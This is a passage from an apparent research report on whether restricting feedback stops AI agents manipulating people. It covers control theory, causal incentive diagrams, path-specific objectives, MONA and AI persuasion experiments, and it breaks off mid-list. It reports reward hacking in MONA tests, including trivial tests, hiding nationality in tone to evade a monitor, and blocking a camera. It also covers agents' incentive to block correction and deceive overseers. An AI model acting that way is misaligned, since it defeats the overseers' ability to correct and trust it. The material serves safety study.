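The example so far concerns a single result, while Shah and Millidge are worried about errors that build up. Let $x(t)$ be how far the agent is from its target at step $t$. A common model is

$$x(t+1) = a\,x(t) + u(t) + w(t).$$

Here $u(t)$ is again the action, and $w(t)$ is a random disturbance with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, so a typical disturbance has size $\sigma$. Disturbances at different steps are independent. The number $a$, a property of the environment, is the share of an error that remains at the next step if the agent does nothing.

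Suppose the agent starts exactly on target. Without feedback, its best plan is to do nothing, since a disturbance is as likely to push one way as the other. After $t$ steps its error is

$$x(t) = w(t-1) + a\,w(t-2) + \cdots + a^{t-1}w(0).$$

The variances of independent disturbances add up, with each one multiplied by the square of its coefficient. The variance of the error is therefore

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + a^2 + a^4 + \cdots + a^{2(t-1)}\right) = \sigma^2\,\frac{a^{2t}-1}{a^2-1}.$$

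If $a$ is exactly 1, the sum has $t$ equal terms, so the variance is $t\sigma^2$ and the typical error, its square root, is $\sigma\sqrt{t}$.

An agent with full feedback observes $x(t)$ and chooses $u(t) = -a\,x(t)$, which cancels the old error and leaves $x(t+1) = w(t)$. Its typical error stays at $\sigma$ for as long as it runs. It cannot do better, because the disturbance $w(t)$ arrives after it has chosen $u(t)$.

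The table gives the typical error in three environments (author's own calculation).

| Environment | No feedback, 10 steps | No feedback, 50 steps | No feedback, 100 steps | Full feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damps errors ($a = 0.9$) | 2.2σ | 2.3σ | 2.3σ | σ |
| Preserves errors ($a = 1$) | 3.2σ | 7.1σ | 10σ | σ |
| Amplifies errors ($a = 1.1$) | 5.2σ | 256σ | about 30,000σ | σ |

How much an agent loses by acting without feedback therefore depends on whether errors shrink, persist or grow in its environment. Errors in heating a house shrink, because a room that is too warm loses heat faster. When a navigator estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading alone, every error persists and new ones are added. Errors grew in the Wright brothers' Flyer, which they deliberately made unstable so that it would be easier to manoeuvre. It would crash if the pilot stopped adjusting the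 front rudder.

Errors grow exponentially only when $a$ is above 1, so Millidge goes too far when he says that exponential error growth generally makes planning many steps without feedback impossible. When $a$ is 0.9, an agent can act blind indefinitely and will typically be wrong by about 2.3σ, which may be acceptable. When $a$ is 0, errors don't carry over from one step to the next, and a blind agent does exactly as well as one with feedback, provided that its model is right on average. Sending appointment reminders is probably close to this case, since a badly timed reminder on Monday has little effect on Tuesday's. Writing a large program is more likely to amplify errors, because an agent that misunderstands a file format at the start may build everything else on the mistake.

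How much error a task can tolerate also matters. When a rocket coasts in a straight line, its miss grows in proportion to the distance, far more slowly than exponential growth. Even so, over 225 million kilometres, roughly Mars's average distance from Earth, an aiming error of a hundredth of a degree becomes a miss of about 39,000 kilometres, nearly six times the planet's diameter (author's own calculation).

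Errors can also come from imperfect knowledge of the environment. Antsaklis points out that an open-loop controller must know exactly how the environment behaves and what state it starts in, and can counteract a disturbance only by measuring it directly. When $a$ is 1.1, an error of one millionth of a unit in the estimate of the starting state grows to one unit in 145 steps, even if nothing disturbs the system (author's own calculation). Antsaklis concludes that stabilising an unstable system without feedback is realistically impossible.

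A controller with feedback can still work when it is quite wrong about the environment. Suppose the agent believes that $a$ is 1 when it is really 1.1. It chooses $u(t) = -x(t)$, which leaves a tenth of the old error at each step, and its typical error rises only from σ to about 1.005σ. Any estimate of $a$ between 0.1 and 2.1 would keep the error from growing without limit (author's own calculation). This supports Millidge's claim that a rough model is often enough for control, although the agent must observe the results often. Antsaklis shows that longer gaps between observations make an unstable system harder to stabilise.

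### Why an adversary can defeat any fixed plan

Random disturbances partly cancel one another, but an opponent's actions need not. Suppose an opponent can choose each disturbance, up to a maximum size $W$. If it pushes as hard as possible in the same direction at every step, it moves the result by

$$W\left(1 + a + a^2 + \cdots + a^{t-1}\right) = W\,\frac{a^t-1}{a-1}.$$

After 50 steps this comes to about 10W when $a$ is 0.9, 50W when $a$ is 1, and 1,164W when $a$ is 1.1 (author's own calculation).

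No fixed plan can protect the agent, because the opponent may push in either direction. A plan that leans left to offset a push to the right does even worse against a push to the left. If the task tolerates an error of only 5W, every fixed plan fails against some opponent, even in the environment that damps errors. Keeping the plan secret helps only if the agent happens to guess the direction of the push.

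An agent with full feedback cancels each push at the next step, so its error never exceeds $W$ whatever the opponent does. Shah says engineers can similarly prove that certain controllers will reach their goal safely despite hostile forces of limited size, while a plan made without sensors will typically fail against some force. When control engineers plan for the worst case, they may find no single sequence of actions that is safe against every possible disturbance, even when there is a safe rule for responding to disturbances as they occur.

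AI agents will often have opponents. If a purchasing agent follows a fixed schedule of rising offers, a seller who works out the schedule can wait for the last one. An agent that notices the seller stalling can go elsewhere.

The same reasoning also partly supports people who want to withhold reactions. When an agent is trying to manipulate someone, that person is its opponent. An agent that cannot observe reactions has to send messages it chose in advance, so it cannot change its approach, as it could with feedback, when people recognise the pattern and ignore the messages or warn others.

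The guarantee also requires the agent's actions to be strong enough to offset the error's growth. Suppose $a$ is 1.1 and the agent can correct at most one unit per step. Once the error is above 10, it grows by more than the agent can correct in each step, so the agent can never catch up (author's own calculation). Millidge similarly concedes that a rocket launched towards the ground will crash before any controller can turn it. He therefore wants self-improvement to start from a model that is already fairly well aligned and accepts correction. He suggests that current models such as Claude may be good enough to start from.

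### When people do not know the destination

Shah notes several problems with his analogy. A driver going to Los Angeles knows where the city is, but people do not fully know what they want from AI, so they cannot always tell when it has gone off course. Shah concludes that we also need to manage how people learn what they want, and he lists manipulation as one of the problems that can arise in that process.

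In the formula, this means that the target $r$ can move, and that the agent may help move it. A companion chatbot that talks to someone every day could gradually lead him to want more of what it already provides. His feedback would then show a smaller error, even though the chatbot was no closer to what he originally wanted. Human feedback works as a safeguard only if the people giving it are reasonably free from the agent's influence.

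Shah also considers what happens if AI asks people questions that are too hard for them to answer. He is fairly optimistic, arguing that if only very hard questions remain, developers have probably already taught AI the simpler parts of what people want, which should be enough to prevent human extinction. AI tools could also help people understand the harder questions. But this argument assumes that the hard questions come last. Developers may need to know quite early whether a new model is deceiving them, which could be one of the hardest questions.

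His most serious concession is that an agent may have an incentive to disable whatever corrects it. Suppose an AI keeps an estimate of what people want, updates it from their feedback, and always chooses the action that the current estimate rates best. Blocking future updates will often rate very highly, because an updated AI would pursue something else. If the clinic's agent currently values every booking equally, and expects its manager to forbid late-night messages tomorrow, it can get more bookings by blocking that instruction. A thermostat cannot do this, because it does not plan.

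Shah takes this as a sign that the design is odd, because the AI treats an expected change in its goal as an obstacle. He hopes people could supply the goals, so that the person and the AI pursue a goal together but the AI does not pursue one on its own. He mentions uncertainty about the reward as one possible way to do this. If it works, the AI would have a reason to welcome correction. Without something like this, better observation could make the problem worse, because an agent that sees a correction coming has more chance to avoid it.

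### Sudden changes and imperfect tests

Several readers of Millidge's post doubted that control theory fits self-improving AI. One pointed out that the theory tends to assume quantities that vary continuously, while self-improvement would change an AI in discrete steps, and even a small step could greatly change its behaviour. If an AI becomes much more dangerous once it reaches some level of ability, its past behaviour is also a poor guide to what it will do next.

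A single step could be large enough to put the AI beyond correction, like an error above 10 in the example with limited actions. Steps are not a problem in themselves, because the equation for $x(t)$ already moves in steps.

Delay can make a controllable system uncontrollable, but Millidge argues that AI developers, unlike rocket engineers, can pause after each round of improvement and test the AI for as long as they need. If each round involves weeks or months of retraining, people can also take part in the checks. Pausing would stop small errors from accumulating unnoticed, but it would not help if a single round produced an AI that could fool the tests. Millidge also expects a mostly aligned AI to accept a pause, or at least not to resist strongly, so pausing is least dependable when the AI is badly misaligned and developers need it most.

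Another reader questioned whether AI developers have a usable sensor. Control theory is most helpful when engineers can measure how far a system is from its target but have limited means of moving it. AI developers are in almost the opposite position, because they can change any of a model's parameters but have only a vague idea of the target and no reliable way to measure the distance to it. If they could measure it reliably, the reader argued, they could train the model directly towards the target and would not need control theory.

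The strongest objection to Millidge seems to be that feedback cannot correct an error in its own sensor. Dahleh and colleagues show that the sensitivity and the factor by which sensor errors reach the result always add up to 1. If the sensitivity is 1/61, then 60/61 of any sensor error reaches the result. If a test rates an AI as safer than it is, a strong feedback loop will keep the AI very close to the wrong level of safety. Millidge acknowledges part of the problem when he lists sensors among the unanswered questions, and he expects that observing an AI fully will take significant advances in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

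A third reader thought Millidge had misunderstood the pessimists. According to this reader, they think the first AI will already have the wrong goals and will accept correction only while it is too weak to resist, not that a small initial error grows with each new version. In the formula, this means the gain $K$ falls as the AI becomes more capable. As $K$ approaches zero, the sensitivity returns to 1, as if the developers had no feedback.

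Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that researchers should nevertheless put formal control theory at the centre of AI safety. He divides an AI system and its surroundings into ten layers, from computer hardware up to government and society, and asks what people can measure and adjust in each. He recommends robust control for disturbances that the model of the system leaves out, and stochastic control for systems as unpredictable as language models. Stochastic control can show that a system will stay safe with high probability when an absolute guarantee is impossible. Perrier accepts that the layers for training, behaviour and internal workings have a vast number of variables and are only partly observable. Any guarantee would also depend on an assumption about the disturbances, such as the limit $W$ in the example with an opponent, and nobody yet knows what limit to assume for an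 AI that redesigns itself.

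## The case for cutting only some causal paths

Worley would restrict the feedback that agents get, while Shah and Millidge would keep it. Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey, Sebastian Farquhar and other researchers who study agents' incentives, several of them at DeepMind, would instead change the agent's objective without restricting what it observes. An agent that can score more by changing people has a reason to change them even if it never observes the result. Leaving such changes out of its score removes that reason, however much the agent observes.

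### A choice between two items

Suppose a recommender shows a user one item today and is scored on her total clicks today and tomorrow. Item X gets 5 clicks today and 5 tomorrow. Item Y gets 4 today, but it shifts her taste in a way she would object to if she knew, and she clicks 8 times tomorrow. Y scores 12 and X scores 10, so a recommender that already has these figures will show Y without observing any clicks.

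Now suppose Y has this effect on only half the users. Y puts the others off, and they click only twice tomorrow. If the recommender cannot tell the two groups apart, Y's expected total is 4 + (8 + 2)/2 = 9 clicks per user, so it shows everyone X. If it can tell them apart, it shows Y to the users it can shift and X to the rest, and averages 11 clicks per user (author's own calculation).

Here withholding information does protect people, because the recommender needs it to find its targets. But the protection depends on how common the targets are. If Y can shift a share $s$ of users, it earns on average

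$$4 + 8s + 2(1-s) = 6 + 6s,$$

which is more than 10 whenever $s$ is above two thirds. If Y can shift four users in five, a blind recommender shows it to everyone. It then shifts just as many people as a recommender that could pick them out, and puts off the remaining fifth as well (author's own calculation).

### Diagrams that show incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses such cases with a causal influence diagram, a chart whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. A decision node represents a choice the agent makes, such as which item to show. A utility node represents something that counts towards the agent's score, such as clicks. Everything else, including the user's taste, is a chance node. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, means the agent knows the value at the start of the arrow when it chooses.

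In the two-item example, one arrow runs straight from the item to today's clicks. Another route passes through the user:

$$\text{item shown} \rightarrow \text{user's taste} \rightarrow \text{tomorrow's clicks}.$$

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive over a variable exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that variable, to a utility node. The user's taste tomorrow lies on such a path, but her taste before she saw any recommendations does not, because the recommender cannot change the past. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticises an earlier definition for including things that an agent cannot feasibly bring about.

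Withholding an observation from an agent deletes an information link, which is a link into the agent's decision. The path from the agent's action through the user's taste to the score stays intact because it leads out of the decision.

An agent that makes several decisions can also have causal paths that run through its own later observations. For instance, it may gain by provoking a reply that reveals something about the user. Withholding the reply from the agent removes its reason to provoke one, but the agent can still gain by changing what the user will click on.

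Deleting an information link changes what the agent can respond to. Everitt and colleagues imagine a university that predicts applicants' grades from the high schools they attended. In their example, race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects her grades, so the most accurate predictor will respond indirectly to race. If the university hides the school from the predictor, the incentive to respond to race disappears. Hiding users' susceptibility from the recommender likewise stops it from choosing its targets, but it can still gain when a message that everyone receives changes people.

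The exact definition of the incentive compares two scores. Let $U$ be the agent's total score under its best policy, and let $U_{T_d}$ be the score if the user's taste $T$ alone took the value that some decision $d$ would have given it. The agent has an instrumental control incentive over her taste if, for every best policy and some $d$,

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{T_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U].$$

When Y works on everyone, the best choice is Y and the score is 12. If the user saw Y today but tomorrow had the taste that X would have given her, the score would be 4 + 5 = 9, so the incentive exists. When Y works on half the users, a blind recommender shows X, for an expected score of 10. Giving the users the tastes that Y would have produced adds three clicks for one half and takes three away for the other, so the expected score is still 10 and there is no incentive (author's own calculation). The path is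 there in both cases. A missing path rules out the incentive, but when there is a path, whether the incentive exists depends on the numbers. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams cannot show how strong an incentive is, and that the designer has to know what causes what.

### Scoring people as if they had not changed

Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts the original user would have made. In the two-item example, tomorrow's clicks then count as 5 whichever item the recommender shows. X is worth 10 and Y is worth 9 for every user, so even a recommender that knows exactly who is susceptible shows X.

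The model has to predict the original user's clicks, but ordinary usage data comes from people whom earlier posts have already changed. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw only that post.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns this idea into a general method. The paper calls part of an environment delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy for deliberate action to harm it. One example is political beliefs. A path-specific objective rewards an agent for the effects of its actions except those that pass through the delicate part.

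1. Decide which part of the environment, $Z$, is delicate.
2. Choose a default action $\bar a$, and estimate the value $Z_{\bar a}$ that the delicate part would take after it.
3. Score each possible action $a$ by the total reward it would bring if the delicate part took that value anyway:

$$U(a, Z_{\bar a}).$$

The default for the delicate part can come from a policy that the designer trusts or from a rule about how people usually change. The simplest method assumes that the delicate part will stay as it is now. The estimate must not depend, even indirectly, on what the agent actually does, or the agent will again have an incentive to influence the delicate part.

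An agent with this objective can still observe the delicate part. In a small test, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him in and scores 10. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as the delicate part and score each plan as though he will stay where he is. Pushing him then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long way. When they make a tenth of its moves random, it sometimes pushes him in by accident. It then sees that the short way is clear and takes it, with no incentive to help him out of the river. These accidents raise its average score to 1.43.

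This method separates effects the designer wants to reward from effects the designer doesn't, which ordinary feedback treats alike. The clinic's reminder agent could still observe that a message had bounced and send it again, because the clinic wants to reward it for getting messages delivered. But the clinic would count bookings as if each patient were as willing to come as she would have been after a plain reminder, so making her feel guilty would earn the agent nothing, even if it could read her reply. The counterfactual oracle similarly gains nothing by manipulating readers, because it earns reward only when nobody has read its answer.

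Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked on an article became more likely to return, and all users became more interested in the topics they saw. Every ten steps, copies of the best-performing recommenders replaced the worst, which favoured recommenders that made users' tastes more predictable. Averaged over 100 runs, the path-specific objective slowed the drift in tastes without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. But tastes still drifted, as they did to some extent even when the recommendations were completely random.

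### Approval instead of outcomes

A path-specific objective requires a causal model of the people it protects. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", describes a method that doesn't need one. Rohin Shah, one of its developers, compared AI with a car that needs sensors. The method is compatible with his argument because it changes the training loop but not the execution loop.

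In ordinary reinforcement learning, training credits an action with all the reward that follows it. For an action at step $i$ of a task with $T$ steps, this is the expected value of

$$r_i + r_{i+1} + \cdots + r_T,$$

where later rewards may count for less. MONA credits the action only with

$$r^I_i + r^A_i.$$

Here $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A_i$ is an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. The overseer must give this approval without checking what the action led to. The agent can still observe the results of each step and respond to them in the next, but training never reinforces an early action for turning out to be useful later.

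MONA is designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in a way its designers would not want, through two or more steps that work only in combination. Farquhar and colleagues use the path test to show that a MONA agent has a control incentive over the current state, reward and approval, but not over later states and rewards. An ordinarily trained agent has a control incentive over all of them.

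An agent trained this way can still act with foresight, because the overseer can supply it through approval. If approval equals the future reward that an optimal policy would collect, MONA learns an optimal policy. MONA does at least as well as a human expert if approval equals the future reward that the expert would collect. The proofs of both results assume that training works perfectly.

### Three tests of MONA

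Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings designed to encourage reward hacking. In the two settings that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, both methods used the same rewards at each step. The methods differed only in whether training passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

In the coding setting, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model often repeated one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only the numbers 1 to 5, already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced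 higher measured rewards, but MONA's code did better on tests that the model had not written. The setting is somewhat artificial, because the developers had to tell the model to be a bad programmer so that training could improve it.

The loan setting also had two steps. The model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In this invented data, cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. With 1 point for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best average score without nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary model scored well above this while almost never setting off the monitor that penalised mentions of nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and to use that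 tone to decide. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary model's performance dropped sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

In Camera Dropbox, an agent on a four-by-four grid earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so the designers expect one point per game. The agent can instead block the camera with one box and then push both in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the MONA team's published data. Ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5% of games and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. MONA also worked when training started from an agent that always cheated, so its success does not depend on the agent never discovering how to block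 the camera.

Agents trained with MONA earned less measured reward in all three settings, but the reward they missed came from writing trivial tests, discriminating and blocking a camera. In other tasks, the lost reward could come from better performance. Farquhar and colleagues doubted that MONA could have found move 37, the move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake, because no overseer would have seen its value in advance. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 because they thought developers could probably still detect and correct those systems' reward hacking.

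### Where the approval comes from

MONA's results depend on keeping outcomes out of the approval. In one version of the loan test, the researchers gave the summary to a frozen copy of the model and used the result of its decision as the approval. The model in training learned to slant its summaries so that the copy would unknowingly take nationality into account, and the reward hacking came back.

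Farquhar and colleagues expect a trade-off between safety and the range of plans the agent can use. The safest overseer approves only actions that would help it finish the task on its own, which limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. An overseer that predicts how useful an action will be, without observing the result, allows more plans and is still fairly safe. A prediction market would allow even more, but its traders might notice the hidden code in a loan summary and correctly predict a high score without mentioning the code. At the other extreme, the overseer waits for the real outcome and rewards that, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

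The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already solved the task as intended, and real overseers will not be that good. Heath replaced it with simple learned models that estimated whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or to cheating. His best run had no reward hacking, but showed the intended behaviour in only 11.9% of games. The low success rate may be mostly due to short training, since he trained for at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original experiment. He also ran most versions only once. As he points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. It is therefore unclear whether learned approval is safe. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists MONA among the remedies for deceptive agents, but the evidence for it so far comes from small environments built to test it.

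### What a person would have been like otherwise

A path-specific objective needs an estimate of how someone would have turned out if the agent had acted differently. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt note that, beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot establish the effects they want to reward. Designers therefore need a simulation or further assumptions. They also need a way to measure beliefs and tastes.

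In the two-item example, the choice of default does not matter. If the designers took Y as the default and scored everyone as though Y had shifted them, tomorrow's clicks would count as 8 for either item, and X would still win by 13 to 12 (author's own calculation). The default matters when the same action scores differently for people with different tastes. For example, whether a month of cookery lessons scores well depends on whether the imagined user would have become interested in cooking. If someone has used a video app for five years, the app has already affected all her tastes, so freezing her present taste builds those effects into the default.

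The method also cannot distinguish manipulation from influence that people welcome. A language tutor is meant to change what its pupil knows, but if the designers treat her knowledge as delicate, the tutor gets no reward for teaching her. It may also be rewarded for flattering her if they don't treat her confidence as delicate. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt accept that deciding what is delicate is a complicated ethical question. The method therefore seems best suited to cases where designers can name something the agent should not change, such as a voter's party or the code that calculates the agent's own reward.

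### Effects that nobody rewards

An agent may still influence something systematically after its incentive to do so has been removed. *Counterfactual control incentives*, by Armstrong and Gorman, makes this criticism of the approach, and Farquhar, Carey and Everitt take it up. For example, the article that most interests someone with a certain view of the world may also be the one that radicalises her, so an agent that recommends it could radicalise her without having any incentive to.

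The same thing happens in the two-item example if Y earns 6 clicks today instead of 4. Under the path-specific objective, Y is then worth 6 + 5 = 11, against 10 for X, so the recommender shows Y and shifts the user's taste as a side effect (author's own calculation). Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call part of an environment stable if actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it, and they claim safety only where this holds. They think political preferences may be fairly stable, since people already withstand influence from many directions, but the tastes in their own simulation are not stable, and they drift.

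Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, concede that path-specific objectives do nothing about echo chambers. An alternative is to penalise the agent for any change in people's preferences, but preferences also change by themselves, so the agent would gain by keeping users from developing new interests. Path-specific objectives avoid this problem because the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing changes in preferences.

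### The overseer is a person too

MONA removes the agent's reason to set up later rewards, but approval still creates a causal path from the agent's action, through a person, to its score. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent still has an incentive to convince a human rater that an action will turn out well, and that MONA cannot prevent single-step reward hacking, such as telling users what they want to hear.

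Keeping the overseer away from the agent's work would not solve this. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes an agent that plans to write a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. An overseer who reads the novel may come to approve of it because the propaganda has worked, but one who does not read it is less able to judge its effects. If such an overseer rejects whatever he cannot assess, the agent can do only things whose benefits are immediate and easy to explain.

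Another AI could advise the overseer, or researchers could show the overseer what is happening inside the agent. Ward and colleagues diagram both arrangements and find that the causal path through the overseer remains. They also find that the agent gains a new incentive to deceive the adviser in the first arrangement, or to disguise its reasoning in the second.

Even so, MONA can greatly reduce the problem. An agent that learns from outcomes may gain by influencing anyone it deals with, over weeks or months. One that learns from approval gains by influencing how its overseer judges the current step, and a developer can choose overseers carefully, train them and check their work. This advantage disappears when the users are also the overseers. A chatbot that learns from users' ratings of single replies already resembles MONA, and the ratings OpenAI added for GPT-4o came from the people the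 model was flattering.

### Short-sighted training and far-sighted agents

As with the counterfactual oracle, training that rewards only the current step may still produce an agent that thinks further ahead. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this with a button that gives an agent 1 point in the current episode and takes away 10 points in the next. An agent that considers only the current episode should press it, but suppose it reasons that its predecessor thought exactly as it does. It would then get 1 − 10 = −9 if both press and 0 if neither does, so it may refrain even though it values only its own episode. An agent that reasons this way could also give up reward during training to benefit its later versions, which is the kind of deception that short-sighted training is supposed to prevent.

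As with the oracle, the usual training methods should work against this if training includes situations like the button. But a commenter on the post warned that selecting whole agents by their results could encourage it, since agents that refrain leave their successors better off. The simulated recommenders in the path-specific experiment went through this kind of selection. Developers who want a short-sighted agent therefore have to examine every process that determines which version of it survives, including their choice of which model to release.

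## Whether an agent that cannot see reactions manipulates less

To manipulate someone, an agent needs a motive and a means. Hiding people's reactions from an agent while it works leaves the motive in place, as the incentive diagrams showed, but it could weaken the means. Persuasion experiments give some idea of how much. Most of them measure only how far opinions moved, so their results include the effects of honest argument as well as manipulation.

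### Conversations and single messages

In the largest experiments, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models tried to persuade people in the UK on 707 political issues. The paper reports 76,977 participants, but some people took part more than once, and there were 42,357 individuals. They rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100 before and after the experiment. Most had a conversation of up to ten turns with a model, while some instead read a 200-word message written by a model that never saw how they responded.

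GPT-4o's message moved opinions by 6.1 points compared with a control group, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved them 2.94 points further. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points and conversation added 3.60. The paper reports these gains as 41% and 52%, although 2.94 is 48% of 6.1 (this report's calculation). When the models could not see reactions, they therefore had about two thirds of the effect they had in conversation.

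The advantage of conversation also faded. A month later, the effect of talking to GPT-4o had fallen to 3.17 points and the effect of reading its message to 3.00. These estimates are too rough to rule out a lasting difference of about a point (author's own calculation).

Even the immediate advantage mixes the effect of seeing reactions with other differences between a conversation and a static message. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, while most adults can read a 200-word message in about one. A conversation also has room for more facts, and the strategies that used more facts persuaded people more. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, and conversations averaged 5.6 claims across all the experiments. If GPT-4o's conversations matched that average and its static message contained no claims, claims would explain about 1.7 points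 of its 2.94-point advantage (author's own calculation). The rest could come from the extra time, from the effort people made to put their own views into words, or from the model's answers to their objections, which are the only one of these factors that requires the model to see reactions.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested eight persuasion strategies. The one that relied most on listening was deep canvassing, in which the model draws out a person's views at length before arguing. It persuaded people less than a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. An instruction to supply facts and evidence beat the plain one by 2.29 points, and an agent can follow that instruction without observing anyone.

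Having information about people in advance did not help much either. In some conversations the model had the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and sometimes also their age, party and other details. This added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. The recommender in the two-item example gained by finding the users it could shift, but that works only if people respond very differently to the same item, and they apparently did not on these political questions.

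### Giving each format the same arguments

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that conversations with GPT-4 were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. They ran two experiments in the United States, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. Some participants read the generic message, some read one tailored to their survey answers, and others had a six-turn conversation. In the conversations, the model either argued directly or used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that helps people find their own reasons to change. The quality of the arguments was similar across approaches, and each approach moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points.

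This conflicts with the British result less than it seems to. The American experiments could reliably detect differences of 2 points or more. If conversation makes a message 50% more effective, as it did in Britain, an effect of 2.5 points would rise to 3.75. That difference of 1.25 points would probably have gone undetected (author's own calculation).

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, controlled the content more tightly by giving three groups of about 280 Americans the same arguments about immigration. The aim was to move them towards the middle of a seven-point scale. One group read the arguments as a list. Another chatted with GPT-4o, which had the list. The third chatted with a person who had the list and would earn a dollar for changing the participant's mind. The list alone produced the largest shift, but no format did significantly better than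 another.

The study had no untreated group, so part of each shift may have come from people with extreme opinions giving milder answers the second time they were asked. That should affect all three formats about equally, so they can still be compared. People who chatted with GPT-4o felt that it had addressed their individual concerns better, as one would expect from an agent that can read replies. But this feeling did not predict who changed their mind once Walter controlled for how much people had learned and how much they trusted the source.

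The chatbot had more of an advantage in another experiment that matched content. *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presented the same five arguments for recycling or public transport in an essay, a chatbot and a text-based game. The chatbot could respond to what people told it. When one participant said the money saved on commuting would buy a laptop and a phone, it praised the idea before moving on to emissions. Participants rated the chatbot best, and it increased how important they thought the topic was. However, the researchers did not hold time constant across the formats, and people's impressions were an unreliable guide to what they had learned. Game players reported learning less than essay readers did, but scored higher on a quiz a day later.

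*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) also found no significant difference between eight tests of single messages and four of interactive exchanges. But it compared language models with human persuaders, so it bears on the question only indirectly. Twelve results are also too few to rule out a modest advantage for interaction.

An agent may also care more about what people do than what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that telling a model to use information increased support for a petition more than other instructions did, but did not produce more signatures. In one of its two studies, that instruction was the least effective at getting people to sign. The clinic's agent might therefore convince patients that check-ups are worthwhile without getting them to book one. It is unknown whether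 reading patients' replies would help the agent more with bookings than with opinions.

### A chatbot that receives heart rates

None of these experiments gave two chatbots the same conversation and hid the reactions from only one of them. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) came closest. Its 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size while GPT-4 Turbo argued against their opinions. Each person had four conversations, and in two of them the model received the measurements at every turn, with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. For the first half of the session, participants did not know that the model could receive the measurements.

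People moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and in 12 of 46 without them. Before they knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with it and 2.33 without it. Longer conversations cannot explain these differences, because replies were about the same length and conversations with sensing were slightly shorter. However, about 68% of the chatbot's replies contained a question when it had the measurements, compared with 92% when it didn't.

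The model received the extra instructions only when it also received the measurements, so the experiment cannot show which of them made the difference. In a preliminary test, judges saw signs of adaptation to emotion in 99.6% of cases when the model had both, 15.1% when it had only the instructions, and 2.8% when it had only the data. This suggests that the model needed both to adapt visibly, but it doesn't show that the adaptation was accurate or persuasive. Sending the model someone else's heart rate, with the same instructions, would be a better test. The sample was also very small. Sensing was associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07).

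Even so, this is the most worrying result about the execution loop. A patient chooses to send a clinic an angry reply, but people don't choose to reveal their pulse, and many would object to a chatbot using it to change their minds. Wei and colleagues recommend that such systems offer a mode with no sensing.

Not seeing reactions matters less when an agent can reach many people. If a single message has two thirds of the effect of a conversation, an agent that sees no reactions needs about one and a half times as many readers to produce the same total change in opinion (author's calculation). These readers may be easy to find, because reading a message takes far less effort than a long political discussion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that current models were more persuasive than the expert humans it tested. However, the conversations had a median length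 of 14 minutes, which is hard to reproduce when people aren't paid to take part. The paper notes that for mass persuasion, exposure can matter more than how persuasive each message is.

### Training a model on users' approval

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the models to persuade people, but training can unintentionally give a model a similar motive. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already undergone safety training, and repeated the following steps until users' satisfaction stopped rising.

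1. The model talks to simulated users, which are themselves language models.
2. The simulated users rate its replies, as real users might with a thumbs up or down.
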